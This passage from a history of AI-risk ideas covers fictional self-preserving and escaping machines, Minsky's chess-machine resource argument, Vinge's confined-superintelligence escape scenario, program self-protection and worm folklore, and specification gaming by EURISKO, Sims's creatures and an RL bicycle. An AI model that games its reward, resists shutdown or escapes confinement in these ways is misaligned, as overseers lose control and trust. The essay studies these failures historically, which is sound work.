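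In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program breaks into one computer system after another and copies itself into each. It then finds ways to make itself more intelligent, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser credits the book with the idea of convergent instrumental goals, which are aims, such as survival and gaining resources, that help with nearly any other aim. The term came much later, and applying it makes the novel seem closer to Minsky's remark than it is. Ryan's program spreads through other people's computers from the start, so the novel never shows a harmless task leading to a search for more hardware.

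James P. Hogan came closer in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). Surveyors on the Moon ask a computer network to remove a ridge, expecting it to send excavators. Instead, the network takes over a launcher built to throw ore into space and bombards the ridge, which is faster but nearly kills the surveyors. They hadn't mentioned their own safety because nobody would think to, and nobody had assigned the launcher to the job. Scientists then install a more advanced system that can learn on an isolated space station and try to switch parts of it off to see whether it will defend itself, which it does.

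Hogan's scientists sensibly run their test before connecting the new system to the Earth, where a failure would be far worse. None of the other characters in these stories tries anything like it. But such a test can miss a machine that pretends to be dead, as Ryan's does.

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in an imaginary world on a computer network. One of them, the Mailman, is quietly taking over computers and governments. It turns out to be a security program that the US National Security Agency abandoned years earlier and forgot to remove. The Mailman answers its allies only after long delays because it doesn't have enough computing power to pass for a person in live conversation. It began with an ordinary protective task, and its ambitions grew as it gained hardware. Of these stories, *True Names* comes closest to showing a useful goal leading to a takeover,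 though Vinge says little about how one led to the other.

### Who advised the writers

Some of these writers knew the field first-hand. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. He told Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*, that the idea for *True Names* came to him around 1978 or 1979, when a stranger started typing messages to him on the university's computer. The two tried for a while to guess each other's identity. Vinge then told the stranger he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, and realized afterward that he had just lived a science fiction story.

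Hogan had worked for the computer manufacturer DEC in the 1970s, according to 情報処理's *忘れられない本* (2015), a Japanese researcher's recollection of the novel. In the Libertarian Futurist Society's *The Hogan interview, part 2*, he says he wrote about AI because every science fiction writer has to write one book about time travel and one about artificial intelligence. Tangent Online's *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* has a story about Minsky pacing his living room in excitement over Hogan's idea for a later book about virtual reality. The story is evidence that they knew each other by then, but it doesn't show that Minsky advised him on the 1979 novel.

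Minsky knew many of these writers. He recalls in *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, an interview recorded in 2011, that he read very little except science and science fiction. He counted Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as friends and mentioned Vinge as part of his circle. Clarke lived on the third floor of Minsky's house for a time. Friendship alone does not establish a link between a researcher's idea and a particular plot, though ideas could easily have passed in either direction.

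David Stork, who made a documentary about *2001*, writes that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence than Minsky on the film's vision of computing. Minsky's own account is more modest. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls that Kubrick first visited him to learn about computer graphics, and later asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have good voices but doubted that they would understand very well what they were saying. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine.

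The two accounts are compatible, because a consultant can influence how a computer looks and talks without knowing that it will kill anyone. Clarke's novel names Minsky and Good as the scientists who discovered how to grow artificial brains. The You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good* also lists Good as a consultant to Kubrick on supercomputers, though this is weaker evidence than a first-hand account. If Good did discuss control with Kubrick, he would have done so before publishing his argument about the off switch.

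Minsky also warned in his afterword to *True Names* that people rarely know exactly what they want from machines. In the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* (2024), Krešo Josić compares this danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

### Perfect chess

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, recorded the chess remark in a note to his technical report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015). He recalls a conversation with Minsky from about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee at MIT. They were discussing how large goals give rise to smaller ones. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that for a machine trying to play perfect chess, a potential subgoal is to turn the universe's resources into computers.

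The infant example makes the stranger one easier to accept because it shows that a subgoal can be far larger than the goal it serves. A drink of water is a small goal, and learning a language takes years, but a child who can ask for water will get it more reliably and can ask for everything else as well.

Suppose the chess machine tries to find the best move in every position. There are about $N = 10^{44}$ positions. If one computer examines $r = 10^{18}$ of them a second, then $k$ computers sharing the work will need

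$$T = \frac{N}{kr} = \frac{10^{26}}{k} \text{ seconds.}$$

A single computer would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Doubling the number of computers, $k$, halves the time whether the machine has one or a trillion, so more hardware helps until the work is almost done.

The machine could also use some of its equipment to build more equipment. The table uses an invented weight of 100 tonnes per computer and leaves out the practical difficulties of moving matter and dividing the work.

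| Plan | Final weight of the computers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one computer | 100 tonnes | $3 \times 10^{18}$ years |
| Start with a billion computers | $10^{11}$ tonnes | $3 \times 10^{9}$ years |
| Start with one and double the number every year | $2 \times 10^{20}$ tonnes | 61 years |

The last plan would use about three times as much material as there is in the Moon. It would also have to store the answers, which would weigh about five million billion tonnes even at one silicon atom per answer. The machine could prefer this plan without being hostile to anyone. Its score doesn't include people, so they affect its choices only if they can help or get in the way.

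A clever machine would not need to check every position. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007 with about $10^{14}$ calculations, although the game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. If the exponent for chess could be reduced in the same proportion, the machine would need to examine about $10^{30}$ positions. This is only a guess, but it would cut the time for a single computer to about 30,000 years. The machine would then have less reason to acquire hardware, but a second computer would still save 15,000 years.

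Minsky's goal, perfect chess, is vastly harder to achieve than beating human players, though the two sound almost the same. A machine told only to beat people at chess would soon have all the equipment it could use. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, with far less equipment than perfect play would require.

Changing the instruction can remove the incentive. Telling the machine to choose each move within three minutes is not enough, because a larger computer would find a better move in that time. The instruction would have to limit the hardware too, for example by asking for the best move that this computer can find in three minutes. Hitch would have been suspicious of such limits, as he was of the ban on warships staying in harbour, but this limit reflects the owner's wish for a game of chess at a reasonable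 cost.

The argument also requires a machine whose set of actions, $X$ in the earlier notation, includes obtaining computers. The chess programs of 1990 could only choose moves on a board, so they could not have ordered more hardware, however badly their programmers had worded the goal. The machine must also be able to work out that more hardware would improve its play. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to choose better moves but had no way to evaluate the effect of a better computer.

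Even a machine with all these abilities might leave the universe alone. Taking other people's property could lead them to shut it down, and a machine weaker than its owners may do better by asking them for an upgrade. According to Drexler, Minsky was careful to call the conversion a *potential* subgoal. The arithmetic shows that a chess machine has a reason to acquire resources, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what it can get and what it risks by trying.

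The remark nevertheless implies a reason for a machine to protect itself, which Good's argument about the off switch lacked. A chess machine can't finish its analysis if it is switched off, so it has the same reason to protect itself as it has to acquire computers. Because this reason doesn't depend on vanity or ambition, leaving those qualities out of the design would not make the machine safe.

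### How far to trust the recollection

Drexler published the remark about 25 years after he heard it. By then, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made examples of this kind widely known, and Drexler cites the book in his report and assumes that readers know its arguments. People often remember the gist of an old conversation but retell it in language from later ones, so the exact wording is not reliable. The date is also only approximate.

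The details do suggest a real memory. Someone who had picked up the example from recent reading would more likely have remembered paperclips than chess, and the thirsty infant is an odd detail to invent. Drexler also gains little from the story. He says that "procrastination ensued" after Minsky advised him to write up his own ideas about managing untrustworthy AI systems.

Minsky's other writings make the remark plausible without confirming it. In a passage reproduced in *The Mind of the Machine*, he called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, and he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control". The passage is about superior machines in general and mentions neither chess nor resources. In a chapter that Minsky (1992) drafted for a novel, someone asks a robot to fetch some paper, and the robot asks how many sheets.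 The novel was *The Turing Option*, which he wrote with Harry Harrison and which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minsky, Marvin* lists as his only one. So within about two years of the conversation, Minsky was writing about an instruction that leaves out a quantity.

Minsky probably did say something like this to Drexler. If so, a leading researcher had worked out the argument by about 1990. But the conversation was private and there is no early written record of it, so it doesn't show that anyone who wrote about AI risk in the following decade had heard the argument from him.

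### The Riemann hypothesis version

In another widely known version of the story, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit this example to Minsky in an edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* published after 2000, writing only that he "once suggested" it.

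*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes a machine that turns the solar system into computing material and kills everyone in the process. According to the entry, the idea "possibly" came from Minsky, in a slightly different phrasing. The entry cites a fuller discussion in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the earliest dated work in this chain of references. No printed version from before 2000 has been found, under Minsky's name or anyone else's.

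Minsky may have used both examples, since he talked to many people and the argument works equally well with either. Or he may have made one remark, and people changed the task as they repeated it. The entry's "slightly different phrasing" would fit the chess version, but also many others. The two attributions aren't fully independent either, because by 2015 Drexler could easily have read that Minsky was the source of the Riemann example, and this could have influenced how he remembered the conversation.

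One advantage of the Riemann version over chess is that nobody could say in advance how long the search for a proof would take, or even whether a proof existed. Chess is finite, so a programmer can calculate roughly how large a computer would be needed to finish the work. After a century of searching for a proof without success, nobody could tell whether the machine needed twice as much hardware or a billion times as much. But finding a proof would end the search, and the machine would then have no use for the computers except to check the proof again.

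### Vinge and the locked room

Evidence from the time supports one part of Drexler's later account, that he was thinking about untrustworthy AI in those years. In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge discusses Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge also quotes Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion, so Good is a documented source for the essay. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences, because such machines would not remain people's tools.

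Vinge argued that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He argues that within years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a master who spent one minute reading an answer would give the prisoner almost two years to prepare the next one. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might understand a fast machine too late to correct it, and in Vinge's example the prisoner can also use the delay to plan against its masters.

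He doesn't explain why the machine would want to leave. He asks readers to picture themselves in the locked house, so they supply their own desire for freedom, which a machine may not have. Minsky's chess player would have a reason to leave even if it didn't care about freedom. Its work would take $3 \times 10^{18}$ years inside the house, and it could finish sooner by using the computers outside.

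In 2015, Drexler returned to the idea of confinement with proposals that he traced back to plans he had outlined to Minsky. He wanted to strip a learning system down to the smallest version that could still learn, then control what knowledge people gave it. A machine that knows about aircraft design but nothing about language or politics would have trouble writing persuasive advice. He also suggested restarting the system from a saved copy so that it would not carry information from one task to the next.

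Restarting a confined machine is a good defense against plotting that takes years, because each restart erases the plot. It works less well if the machine is as fast as Vinge supposed. At a million times human speed, a one-hour task would give the machine the equivalent of about 114 years of human thinking before the restart.

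## Programmers' folklore about literal machines, 1970–1995

While Good, Minsky and Vinge were reasoning about machines that nobody had built, programmers were telling each other stories about what the machines they used every day did when an instruction was slightly wrong. Unlike Wiener's war game or Minsky's chess player, the programs in these stories had run, or were said to have run, and almost none of them optimized anything.

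### The Jargon File

The best written record of this folklore is the Jargon File, a glossary of slang that programmers at the Stanford and MIT artificial intelligence laboratories compiled from the 1970s on. *What is this?*, the introduction to an online archive of early versions, dates the archive's oldest copy to 12 August 1976. Each laboratory kept a master copy, and anyone who changed one had to send the new file to the other laboratory. In *Hacker's Dictionary following (long!)*, a user called hansen (1982) posted the glossary to the discussion network Usenet with those instructions still at the top.

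A printed edition came out in 1983, and the File then went unrevised for seven years. Steele and Raymond (1990) revived it with a draft of *The Jargon File* dated 12 June 1990. They took more than half of its entries from Usenet and from users of the Unix operating system and the C language. MIT Press published a later version as *The New Hacker's Dictionary* in 1991, and the Jargon File's *revision history* lists further editions in 1993 and 1996.

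Slang may be older than the first version of the Jargon File that contains it, and the long gap between versions makes terms from the 1980s hard to date precisely. Steele and Raymond preferred terms that people at two different sites had submitted independently. That is a fair test of whether programmers used a word, but it can't establish that the event behind the word took place. Dated copies can also contain later additions. One copy of the June 1990 version has a signed note on what a word had come to mean in "the later 90's".

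Programmers early on had words for the gap between the stated objective and the intended goal. *The Jargon File*, a text from the early 1980s by Steele, Finkel and colleagues, defines a "demented" program as one that works as designed although the design is bad. Under "feature", it explains that a program may respond in a surprising but not strictly incorrect way because its author never considered the case. A "misfeature" may have been a sensible choice until circumstances changed. The 1990 draft adds "search-and-destroy mode", a nickname for a text editor's search-and-replace command, which can do unlimited damage if the user picks the pattern carelessly. For example, replacing every "cat" with "dog" also turns "category" into "dogegory".

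The draft also has some evidence about what programmers read, which is missing for the 1950s, so it is unclear whether people in computing then read stories about over-obedient machines. According to its entry on science fiction fandom, almost all hackers (meaning enthusiastic programmers) read science fiction or fantasy avidly, and the words they took from it include "virus" and "worm". Raymond was a fan himself and may have exaggerated. The draft credits Drexler with the term "assembler" for a microscopic robot that copies itself, so his ideas about nanotechnology had reached programmers' slang by 1990.

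### One late packet

A fault in the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a clear case of a machine following a bad rule exactly. The protocol's 1981 specification described a simple way to send files over a network, which computers without a disk used to fetch the software they needed to start up. The sender splits the file into 512-byte blocks and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one before sending the next. Packets can get lost, so each side has a timer and repeats its last message if no answer arrives in time.

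*RFC1123* (1989), the Internet Engineering Task Force's list of requirements for computers on the Internet, calls the fault the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome". It traces the fault to a rule that allows either side to resend its current packet whenever it receives an old duplicate. A single late acknowledgement is enough to set it off.

| Step | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends block 1 | Acknowledges block 1, but the network delays the message |
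| 2 | Times out and sends block 1 again | Acknowledges block 1 again |
| 3 | Receives the late acknowledgement and sends block 2 | Acknowledges block 2 |
| 4 | Receives the second acknowledgement of block 1 and sends block 2 again | Acknowledges block 2 again |
| 5 | Receives the first acknowledgement of block 2 and sends block 3 | Acknowledges block 3 |
| 6 | Receives the second acknowledgement of block 2 and sends block 3 again | Acknowledges block 3 again |

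(The IETF's own version of this exchange has a misprint, in which the receiver acknowledges a block that nobody has sent yet.)

The pattern lasts until the end of the file, unless the network loses one of the duplicates. A file of 100,000 bytes takes 196 blocks, so a delay at the first block raises the number of data packets from 196 to 392. Another late acknowledgement would mean three copies of each later block. Congestion often causes these delays, and the extra packets add to it, which causes more delays.

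If the transfer finishes, the file is always correct, so a programmer who tested the protocol by comparing the file before and after would have found nothing wrong. The stated objective was to deliver the file, and the rules did not limit how much of the shared network a transfer could use.

The IETF required a one-line fix that forbids the sender from ever resending the current block because of a duplicate acknowledgement. With this rule, the sender does nothing at step 4, and the transfer takes 197 data packets. The sender still needs its timer in case a block is lost. The published TFTP standard kept the faulty rule until Noel Chiappa revised the standard in May 1992, according to the acknowledgements in *RFC 1350* (1992), in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia.

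The name "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome" suits the TFTP bug better than its users may have noticed. The apprentice in Lucian and Goethe creates a second water-carrier by attacking the first with an axe, just as TFTP creates a second stream of packets through a retransmission meant to repair a fault.

Steele and Raymond's draft has an entry for "sorceror's apprentice mode", but it describes something worse. In their definition, a message causes more than one message to be sent, and each of these sets off the same bug. If every message triggers $m$ others, then after $n$ rounds there are

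$$m^n$$

messages. In TFTP, each packet still triggers only one reply, so $m = 1$ and the traffic stays at double. With $m = 2$ there would be 1,024 messages after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. Their main example is electronic mail, where this can easily happen. Suppose a mailing list has two dead addresses, and the error notices go back to the list. Each notice then goes out to both dead addresses and produces two more.

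RFC 1123 forbids mail programs from answering error messages with error messages. A program that cannot deliver a message must send its error notice with an empty return address. If the notice can't be delivered either, the next program has no address to send another notice to and must stop. Both rules tell a program when to do nothing, the kind of instruction Goethe's apprentice forgot.

The IETF's document appeared eight months before the 1990 draft, so programmers didn't get the name from the draft, which gives no origin for it. A later version of the entry for *sorcerer's apprentice mode* traces the name to Goethe's ballad by way of Disney's *Fantasia*. This is very likely right, but only the name came from the tale, since the engineers found the fault itself in the traffic.

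### Programs that copied themselves

A "wabbit", named after Elmer Fudd's pronunciation of "rabbit", is a program that makes two copies of itself each time it runs, until the computer crashes. The 1990 Jargon File calls it a legendary hack from around 1978 on the PDP-10 computers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and elsewhere. A later version, Cool Jargon of the Day's *wabbit*, changes the machine at Rensselaer to an IBM System/360 and adds a possible ancestor, a 1969 program called RABBITS on a Burroughs computer at the University of Washington. The change may be a correction, but if the editors were unsure which computer it was, the 1978 date is no more certain.

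A wabbit uses up a computer's memory and time, somewhat as Minsky's chess machine turns the universe into computers. The chess machine does this to achieve a goal, but a wabbit only follows a rule to copy itself. It would make its two copies even if doing so were certain to destroy every copy.

The story of Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, set in the mid-1970s, is about two programs that were hard to stop. Programmers at Motorola found a security hole in Xerox's CP-V operating system and reported it. After months without a fix, they wrote the two programs, which used the hole to take over one of Xerox's own development machines. Tapes rewound in the middle of jobs, disk drives shook hard enough to move across the floor, and the programs printed insults to each other on the operator's console. When the staff killed Robin Hood, Friar Tuck detected this and started a new copy within milliseconds,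 and Robin Hood did the same for Friar Tuck. Crashing the system didn't help, because both had added themselves to the list of programs run at startup. The staff finally restarted the machine from a clean tape.

Some of the Robin Hood story is plausible on other grounds. The 1990 draft's entry for "walking drives" says that programmers really did learn to make disk drives creep across a room. But the surviving versions of the story are so close in wording that they must come from one text, so they don't confirm each other. The File of the early 1980s doesn't include the story.

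The Motorola programmers wrote the defences of these two programs line by line, although the pair look more like machines defending themselves than any others in this folklore. Neither program had anything to gain by surviving, and neither could respond when the staff tried something the programmers hadn't planned for. Embarrassing Xerox was exactly what the programmers wanted, so the goal was not badly stated either.

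John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center told a better-documented story in a 1982 article on their "worm" programs. They took the name from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a program that spreads through a computer network and can't be killed. This documented link between science fiction and a laboratory involved a mechanism and a name, but no warning about goals.

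Shoch and Hupp's worm put idle computers to work at night. It had several segments, each on a different machine, which kept checking on one another. If a segment disappeared, the others looked for another idle machine and loaded a copy there. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed computers. They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that every new segment crashed as soon as it started. Because the worm was still missing a segment, the surviving segments went on to the next machine.

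The rule was reasonable as long as new segments usually worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, replacing a lost segment takes on average

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

machines. That is about 1.1 machines when $p = 0.9$ and 100 when $p = 0.01$. When $p = 0$ the worm tries every computer it can reach. Nobody had told it to give up after, say, three failures.

Some of the affected machines were behind locked doors, so the two men couldn't switch everything off. But they had worried vaguely about something like this beforehand and had built in an emergency command. They sent a special packet over the network, and every segment stopped. About a hundred dead machines remained around the building. The accident was embarrassing, and it was also a good argument for building a stop command before it seems necessary.

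### One time in seven

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the Internet on 2 November 1988, and it soon made several thousand computers too slow to use. (The usual figure of 6,000 was a rough guess.) The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, and explained why it attracted attention anyway.

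The worm checked whether each computer it reached was already running a copy. If it had always stopped when a computer reported one, there would have been about one copy per machine. But Morris expected administrators to protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also relied on computers being switched off, typically every week or two, which would kill the copies on them.

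One in seven sounds cautious, but the result depends on how often the question comes up. Once every computer has a copy, every answer is "yes". If each copy asks $r$ times an hour, the number of copies per machine after $t$ hours is roughly

$$N(t) = e^{rt/7},$$

because every new copy starts asking too. The rates in the table are invented, and the formula ignores the fact that an overloaded computer slows down.

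| Questions from each copy | Chance of copying after a "yes" | Copies per machine after a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1 in 7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| One an hour | 1 in 7 | 31 | 26 billion |
| One an hour | 1 in 70 | 1.4 | 11 |

In the first row, weekly restarts would have kept the worm almost invisible. In the second, the computers become useless long before a routine restart. Morris had underestimated how often copies of the worm would meet one another. He could have learned this by testing it on a few isolated machines.

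Morris's mistake resembles Sledge's in "With Folded Hands". Both men weakened a limit on their creation because they expected someone to tamper with it, and both then needed the limit. Wiener had warned that people might understand a fast machine only after it had done its damage. Morris understood the worm well enough, and he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

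Morris's worm was the least purely literal of these programs. It tried several ways of breaking into each computer, including a back door, mentioned by Steele and Raymond, in a mail program. It also guessed passwords from a list, which is a kind of search. But Morris had supplied the methods and the list, and the program did not score the overall result. He wanted the worm to stay hidden, but it could not have found that running fewer copies would hide it better.

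### Do What I Mean

All these programs followed their instructions, but DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", went wrong by departing from them. Warren Teitelman wrote it as part of a system for programming in Lisp, where it corrected spelling mistakes and other common errors instead of just reporting them. Steele and colleagues define the word as able to guess, "sometimes even correctly", what the user intended.

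In the best-known story about DWIM, Teitelman had added it to the program that carried out typed commands at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. The editor there put a dollar sign at the end of the names of its backup copies. To free some disk space, a user typed "delete *$", which meant deleting every file whose name ended that way. There were no such files, so DWIM corrected the command to "delete *" and began deleting every file on the disk. The user stopped it by restarting the machine, after losing about half a dozen files.

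Neither the text from the early 1980s nor the June 1990 draft has this story, though both define DWIM. It appears in later versions of the File, perhaps from the commentary that Steele wrote for the 1983 book. It is second-hand evidence of an actual incident at best, but it is the most useful story in the collection because the user typed exactly the command he meant. A purely literal machine would have reported that there were no such files and deleted nothing.

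It would be easy to conclude from Midas or the broom that a machine should follow people's intentions instead of their words. DWIM tried to. Whether guessing is a good idea depends on what a wrong guess costs. If a guess is right with probability $p$, saves $s$ seconds when right and costs $L$ seconds when wrong, it pays on average only if

$$p\,s > (1-p)\,L.$$

Suppose DWIM is right 99 per cent of the time and a correct guess saves five seconds. Guessing is clearly worthwhile for a misspelled command that prints a date, where a wrong guess might waste ten seconds. But if a wrong guess destroys eight hours' work, the average loss is 288 seconds against a gain of about five, and DWIM would have to be right more than 99.98 per cent of the time to break even. It should have asked the user before deleting anything, which is close to Wiener's proposal that a translating machine offer several versions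 and let an expert choose.

DWIM may also have done a little optimizing, though the story doesn't explain how it chose its correction. A spelling corrector typically looks for the valid command that differs least from what the user typed. If DWIM worked that way, "delete *" would have been a strong candidate, since it differed by only one character. The measure of similarity ($V$ in the earlier notation) would not have included the command's effect on the disk.

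### Teaching beginners to be exact

Teachers used the same material to prepare students for machines that follow instructions literally. *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (1985), by Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman with Julie Sussman, was the textbook for MIT's introductory programming course. It opens by comparing a computational process to a spirit and a program to the spell that conjures it. The book explains that because a working computer carries out a program precisely, beginners must learn, like the sorcerer's apprentice, to foresee the consequences of what they conjure up. It says that programming is much less dangerous than sorcery because the spirits are safely contained, but adds that a small bug in engineering software could bring down an aeroplane or a dam.

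The book names the apprentice, so it certainly draws on the tale. It probably also spread the tale more effectively than Wiener's articles, because students met it on the first pages of a required textbook. The book's lesson is narrower than Wiener's, though. He used the apprentice to ask whether people had put the right purpose into a machine, while Abelson and Sussman used him to warn about small errors in a program whose purpose nobody questions.

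To show what happens when someone follows instructions literally, many teachers ask the class to write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then follow them in front of everyone. If a student writes "put the peanut butter on the bread", the teacher puts the unopened jar on top of the loaf. The student adds a line about opening the jar, and the teacher looks for the next gap. Teachers of both writing and programming use the exercise, and it is hard to date because they pass it on by demonstration.

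A computer given that sentence in 1985 would have printed an error message. The class finds the jar on the loaf funny because they can see that the teacher knows what the student meant, considered several readings and picked a ridiculous one. This makes the teacher more like the holy man behind the monkey's paw, who wanted the wish to go wrong, than like a computer. The exercise is good practice in noticing what one has left unsaid, but it suggests that machines look for ways to misunderstand people, which neither the TFTP sender nor Shoch and Hupp's worm did.

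### Bugs that stay fixed

Programmers who grew up on these stories learned to expect repeatable failures. A literal machine fails the same way under the same conditions, so someone can record the packets, find the faulty rule and change it. A sender that has been changed to ignore duplicate acknowledgements doesn't search for another way to send every block twice, whereas Dantzig's diet program searched for the next highest score after each new cap.

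The folklore shows that competent people often write rules whose consequences they don't foresee, that copying can turn a small mistake into a large one overnight, and that a stop command may not get through in time. It provides no evidence that a machine will invent a harmful plan, or that it will resist being switched off when nobody has programmed it to. Robin Hood and Friar Tuck don't show either, because the Motorola programmers devised what those programs did.

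The stories could also mislead programmers used to literal machines into assuming that every computer disaster comes from a careless instruction, and that more careful instructions would prevent it. Samuel had argued something similar in 1960, when he insisted that machines put out only what people had put in. He would have been right about TFTP, since an engineer could have worked out all six steps in advance by hand. But when a program searches, writing down its objective more carefully doesn't reveal what the search will find. Stories about such programs, including Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, came mostly from research laboratories.

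## Programs that exploited their scoring rules, 1976–1999

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries. It used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, such as a rule to look for a more general version of any operation that has often proved useful. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so it could also rewrite them and invent new ones. Each heuristic had a rating of up to 1,000, called its Worth, and EURISKO tended to prefer heuristics with high ratings.

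The program also recorded the creator of each idea. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, these entries all contained Lenat's name at first, and over time more of them contained the names of heuristics.

Lenat's article *EURISKO* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1983) describes how H59, one of the first new heuristics in the program of that name, quickly reached a Worth score of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They watched it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it earned credit for discoveries that other heuristics had made.

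EURISKO produced many new rules, most of them useless, and kept the ones that scored well. A rule that happened to put its name on other rules' work, as H59 did, would outscore nearly all the others. Selecting rules by score was therefore enough for the program to exploit a loophole, even though no part of it planned to or understood the loophole.

EURISKO's heuristics had access to all of its code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard too. Lenat finally put a small part of the program into protected code that the rest could not modify. In Wiener's 1954 terms, the safeguard had to be a constraint because the program could have rewritten a preference.

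Another bug needed no repair because EURISKO deleted the faulty heuristic itself. This new heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Whose goal the fleet defeated

EURISKO is better known for winning a 1981 national tournament in the war game *Traveller*, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants built about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO had simulated many battles to compare designs, and it entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, but after five exchanges the enemy had no ships left.

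The program also found oddities in the rules, which ran to more than a hundred pages. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

The organizers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO found new ones and won again in 1982. In some later retellings, its fleet also sank its own damaged ships to keep up its speed, but Lenat doesn't mention this in his account of the tournaments. Lenat inspected the results after about every 12 hours of computing and threw out heuristics he thought wrong. He credited the victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

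Lenat admitted that most of the program's findings had little to do with real naval design. The ships exploited a rule that rounded a crew down to a power of ten, for example, which has no equivalent in real combat. But he wanted to win the tournament, and he did. The fleet frustrated the organizers, who had expected plausible warships. Whether it was *specification gaming* (scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended goal) depends on whether we judge by the organizers' intentions or Lenat's. H59 is a clearer example because it defeated Lenat's own goal.

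### Creatures that fell over

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks. A program scored each creature on a task such as walking, kept the best, and altered and combined them to produce new ones. It scored walking by the speed of the creature's centre of mass.

A tall creature can do well on this measure by falling over. A rigid pole 10 metres high has its centre of mass 5 metres up, and when it topples, the centre ends up 5 metres to one side. In a ten-second test, the pole averages half a metre a second. A taller pole does better, so selection favours height over the ability to walk.

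To prevent this, Sims let every creature collapse before the test began. The program switched off friction and muscle forces, waited until the centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then started scoring. Sims also warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any error in the simulated physics, even a rounding error. Unlike the falling pole, which obeys the laws of motion but exploits a bad scoring rule, a creature that exploits a rounding error may be doing well on a good scoring rule because the simulation is wrong.

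The 1994 paper mentions falling over mainly to explain the precaution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, gives a fuller account. Sims was one of its roughly fifty co-authors. The collection describes tall creatures that toppled and even somersaulted, and swimmers that reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The twitching worked because rapid motion made errors accumulate in a crude method of calculating movement. The 1994 paper describes a more accurate method that adjusts its time steps, so the twitching swimmers presumably came from an earlier version of the simulator. Sims's account is first-hand, but he gave it 24 years after the paper.

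### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained program may never reach it by chance and so never learn anything. Designers therefore often add small rewards along the way, a practice called *shaping*, after a method of training animals.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture on the problem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016),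 quotes their comment that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

If the bicycle earns a point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses none for moving away, it can score more by riding in circles than by riding to the goal. A lap with a radius of 20 metres takes it about 40 metres nearer to a distant goal and then 40 metres back, so each lap earns about 40 points. After 25 laps it has about as many points as it would get by riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and it can keep circling to earn more.

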